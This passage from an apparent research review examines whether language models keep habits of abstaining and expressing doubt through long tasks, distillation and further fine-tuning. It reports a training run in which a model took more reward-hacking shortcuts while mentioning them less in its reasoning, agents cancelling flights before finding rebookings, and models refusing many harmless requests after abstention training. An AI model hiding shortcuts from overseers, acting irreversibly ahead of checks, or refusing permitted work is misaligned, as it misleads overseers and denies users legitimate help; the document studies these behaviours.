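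The best comparisons use one model before and after a single stage of training. Kang and colleagues examined two models that had been trained on distilled traces and then with reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 points and the gain from later checks by 0.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the increases were 7.7 and 0.1 points. Rewarding right answers therefore added little to the gain from later checks, as was true of extra demonstrations in the models Kang and colleagues trained themselves. But neither model was compared with a copy that received more demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether further imitation would have improved first answers as much.

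## Tests of whether the habits last

Most studies test a habit in a single reply, soon after teaching it. In use, the habit could fade during a long conversation, disappear when someone removes the demonstrations from the prompt, or change when developers train the model further. The first two risks apply most directly to habits taught through the prompt. Habits trained into the weights do not depend on demonstrations in the prompt, but they can still fade in conversation, and later training can overwrite them.

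### During a long conversation or task

As a conversation grows, the demonstrations at its start make up a smaller share of what the model reads, and the model's own replies also become examples. Since GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last example of a fixed prompt, a model that has just answered twenty easy questions confidently might be too confident on a hard twenty-first. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

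User objections test the habit in a different way. Suppose a model has given 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the user disputes all of them. If the model withdraws half of each, it is giving way half the time whether or not it was right. If it withdraws 25 of the wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones, it is mostly doubting answers that deserve doubt. A test must therefore dispute right answers as well as wrong ones.

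None of the experiments described so far measures either effect. To test fading directly, researchers could ask a model comparable questions at the start of a conversation and after 50 exchanges, then compare its AUROC at the two points.

Related evidence comes from agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that acts at random with probability p succeeds on p(1 − p) of the pairs, or 25% at most. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%.

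Some agents expressed doubt too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled first, found no suitable replacement and then reported the problem. Liu and colleagues call this "post-hoc abstention". A test based only on the final message could count it as a success, so they also check whether the agent took the irreversible step. The study does not show that caution fades over a task, because it does not compare the same decision early and late in the task.

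### After the demonstrations are gone

Because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, a new conversation without the demonstrations returns the model to its earlier behaviour. Context distillation is a way to make prompted behaviour permanent. The developer collects the model's responses with the prompt in place, then trains the model to give the same responses without it. One version minimises

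Σₜ KL( π₀(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where c is the prompt, x the question, y the response, π₀ the original model and π the model in training. A simpler version fine-tunes the model on the collected responses.

This is a form of self-distillation, but it should largely avoid the problem of a teacher that has been given the solution. Reading three traces about other trivia questions gives the teacher no information about a new question, so the doubts it expresses rest on information that the student also has.

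Kim and colleagues in effect used the simpler version when they trained models to stop expressing doubt, and the change remained without the instruction. A prompted change in how a model expresses doubt can therefore outlast the prompt, at least when the model learns to express less doubt.

Researchers could run the opposite test by extending Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training GLM-4 on the responses it wrote with the slow-thinking traces in its prompt and then testing it without the traces. If its AUROC on TriviaQA stayed near the 0.80 it reached with the traces, the model would have kept its improved ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If only its calibration error stayed low, it would have learned to sound less sure in general.

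A model trained with an instruction in the prompt can learn to show the habit only when given that instruction, like the model described earlier that admitted ignorance only when told to. To avoid this, context distillation trains the student model without the prompt.

### Training for better reasoning

Later training can unintentionally weaken a habit. *AbstentionBench* measures recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. For example, one question gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. *AbstentionBench* compared two models trained on reasoning traces, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average. If that is a relative fall, a model that had abstained on 50 of 100 questions that call for abstention would now abstain on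 38.

Recall does not count needless abstentions, so it also falls when a model becomes more willing to answer in general. But the F1 score, which does count them, showed the same trend. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, where they often invented the missing information. They still expressed doubt in their traces but were less likely to act on it by abstaining. Their final answers remained definite, with fewer expressions of uncertainty than the traces.

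The test cut off reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, which might have turned unfinished doubts into guesses. If so, a longer limit should have helped. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its recall fell on one set of altered mathematics problems and did not improve on another.

The researchers also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, to separate the effects of each training stage. Recall improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and again during training on pairs of better and worse responses. It then fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. On questions that lacked essential details, recall had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

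The researchers suspect that rewarding definite answers makes models less likely to abstain, which agrees with the earlier argument about rewarding only right answers. However, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 never received such a reward directly. They learned to reason by imitation, so they may have become too ready to answer by copying traces in which the teacher nearly always reached a solution.

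An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Reasoning training had therefore left some of the ability to abstain intact. But because the instruction told the models what to look for, the result does not show that they would have recognised those situations without it.

### A signal that outlasts its expression

A model that stops admitting ignorance may have lost the information it needs to do so, or it may still have that information but no longer express it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer HotpotQA questions, which made it much less likely to decline unanswerable questions from other tests.

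They then trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether a FalseQA question was answerable, and these did well at every layer. Classifiers trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so fine-tuning had not moved or erased the signal they used. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which failed to abstain from unsolvable problems even though their internal activity reflected whether a problem could be solved.

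FalseQA's unanswerable questions contain false premises, so a classifier can succeed by detecting that a question is odd, which is easier than detecting that the model has a particular fact wrong. The surviving signal may not help much with errors based on false associations, which Cheang and colleagues' classifiers detected poorly.

Shi and colleagues retrained the model on examples of saying "I don't know", and its honesty score rebounded after only 60 weight updates. They take this speed as further evidence that the knowledge was still there. But a model can also quickly learn to refuse everything, and their full results suggest that this was a large part of the recovery.

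The table gives refusal rates on NEC, which asks about real and invented concepts. These rates follow from the published scores if the test has equal numbers of questions about each. The last column gives the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five tests.

| Treatment of the fine-tuned model | Invented concepts refused | Real concepts refused | Average difference, five tests |
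|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% | 31 points |
| Examples of uncertainty in the prompt | 5% | 1% | 14 points |
| Training on "I don't know" examples | 98% | 89% | 33 points |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the HotpotQA training | about 100% | about 99% | 6 points |
| Restoring selected neurons | 82% | 46% | 43 points |

Retraining made the model refuse nearly all questions about invented concepts, but also nearly all questions about real ones. Across the five tests, it barely improved the model's ability to choose which questions to refuse. Mixing refusals into the HotpotQA training was worse, because the model then refused almost everything.

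Shi and colleagues' method, in the last row, better supports their explanation. They scored each neuron by s₁ log(s₁/s₂), where s₁ measures how sensitive performance on the honesty examples is to that neuron and s₂ does the same for HotpotQA. They restored the original weights of high-scoring neurons in the most altered layers, then adjusted those weights to work with the rest of the model. This changed about 20% of the model's weights and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 30.65% to 30.3%.

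Restoring randomly chosen neurons, with the same adjustment, raised the average difference from 31 to 36 points, so a little under half of the improvement did not depend on finding the right neurons. Because the method brings back old weights, its success shows that the lost behaviour is easy to restore from a saved copy of the model, but it is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned weights alone still contained everything needed.

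Surprisingly, the fine-tuned models had lower F1 scores with examples of uncertainty in the prompt than without them in nine of ten comparisons. Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the models' ability to learn from a prompt. If they are right, a prompt that produces good habits in one version of a model may stop working in the next. Testing the same prompt before and after fine-tuning would show whether its effect had weakened.

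### Abstention while training continues

Most studies measure abstention only before and after a stage of training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tracked abstention throughout supervised fine-tuning in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated how much each training example influenced abstention, used those estimates to select 2.5% of the examples, and replaced the responses in them with abstentions. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and compared its recall at each step with that of a model trained on the original data.

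The effect of rewriting the selected examples depended on whether they originally favoured abstention. Some already did, such as a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. Rewriting these often produced a large early gain that gradually shrank. Other examples worked against abstention, such as a vague answer to a question about two obscure pieces of music. The gain from rewriting those tended to appear more slowly and could keep growing, although Gemma3-4B did not follow this pattern.

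One possible reason for the difference is that rewriting the second group removes the opposing examples from the data, while rewriting the first group leaves them there to keep training the model to answer. A developer who wants abstention to last might therefore do better by correcting bad examples than by adding more good ones.

Luo and colleagues measured the gain in their first result against a model that was also still learning, so the gain may have shrunk because that model caught up rather than because the other models forgot. The new abstentions were also part of the same training run as everything else. To test forgetting, researchers would have to finish teaching abstention and then train on data without abstentions.

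### Two kinds of refusal, in either order

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They fine-tuned three models on two sets of examples in turn. The knowledge set trained the models to decline questions they could not answer. The safety set trained them to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones that look similar. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

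| Training | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 42.1% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 8.7% | 21.0% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 19.2% | 26.8% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 12.0% | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 8.3% | 9.5% | 74.8% |
| Both sets mixed together | 14.2% | 18.4% | 16.0% |

Knowledge training cut Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA by 11 points, and about 70% of that reduction survived the safety training that followed. On Natural Questions, about 35% of the reduction survived. More of the reduction survived in the other two models. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 30.3% to 11.0% with knowledge training and were still at 11.6% after safety training. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 19.6% to 9.2%, then to 8.8%. A habit of abstaining learned by imitation can therefore survive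 a second round of fine-tuning, but how much survives depends on the model and the questions.

When the order was reversed, Llama refused almost three quarters of the harmless requests. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses responses broadly if it comes first. The table supports a different explanation, that Llama's behaviour on these requests mostly followed whichever training came last. Safety training alone lowered refusals of harmless requests to 12.4%, while knowledge training alone raised them to 59.6%. Qwen showed the same pattern, but Gemma still refused 79.6% of harmless requests after safety training alone.

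The two kinds of refusal may affect each other because they share part of their internal mechanism. For each kind, Son and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between a request it should refuse and a similar one it should answer. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean the same direction). Training that makes a model more likely to refuse for one reason could therefore make it more likely to refuse for the other.

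Safety training is an unusually easy test of whether abstention lasts, because it also contains refusals. Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment suggests that training on ordinary answers might erase more of the habit.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn a good score without doing the task as intended.

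During the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts grew by 26%, the model would later have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, so most of the 61% fall in wording must have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it did mention. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46.

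Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden from the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning itself caused the change.

The run did not test doubt, but counting words to track doubt has the same problem. Later training that penalises long or hesitant reasoning could make "wait" rarer while the model goes on rechecking its work silently, and training that rewards hesitant wording could raise the count with no increase in checking. Tests of whether habits last therefore need to measure how many errors the model catches and how many questions it rightly declines at each stage of training.

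### Comparing how long each kind of habit lasts

None of these studies compared how well the same habit survives the same later training depending on whether the same model learned it by prompting, imitation or reward. Son and colleagues used fine-tuning both to teach the habit and for the later training. Shi and colleagues tried several ways to restore honesty but did not train the restored models on a new task to see which restoration lasted longest.

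Researchers could compare the methods directly by starting with three copies of a model that states its confidence poorly. One would receive graded examples in its prompt, another would learn from labels based on its own record, and the third would learn from a reward with a Brier penalty. The researchers would choose versions with similar AUROC and accuracy, so that they did not mistake a stronger habit at the start for a more durable one. They would then train all three on the same ordinary questions and answers and test them at regular intervals. The prompted copy would keep its examples during the tests to show whether this training had weakened its response to them.

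The tests would also have to vary the method of later training, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that it affects how much a model forgets. A habit taught by reward might outlast one taught by imitation under one method of later training but not under another.
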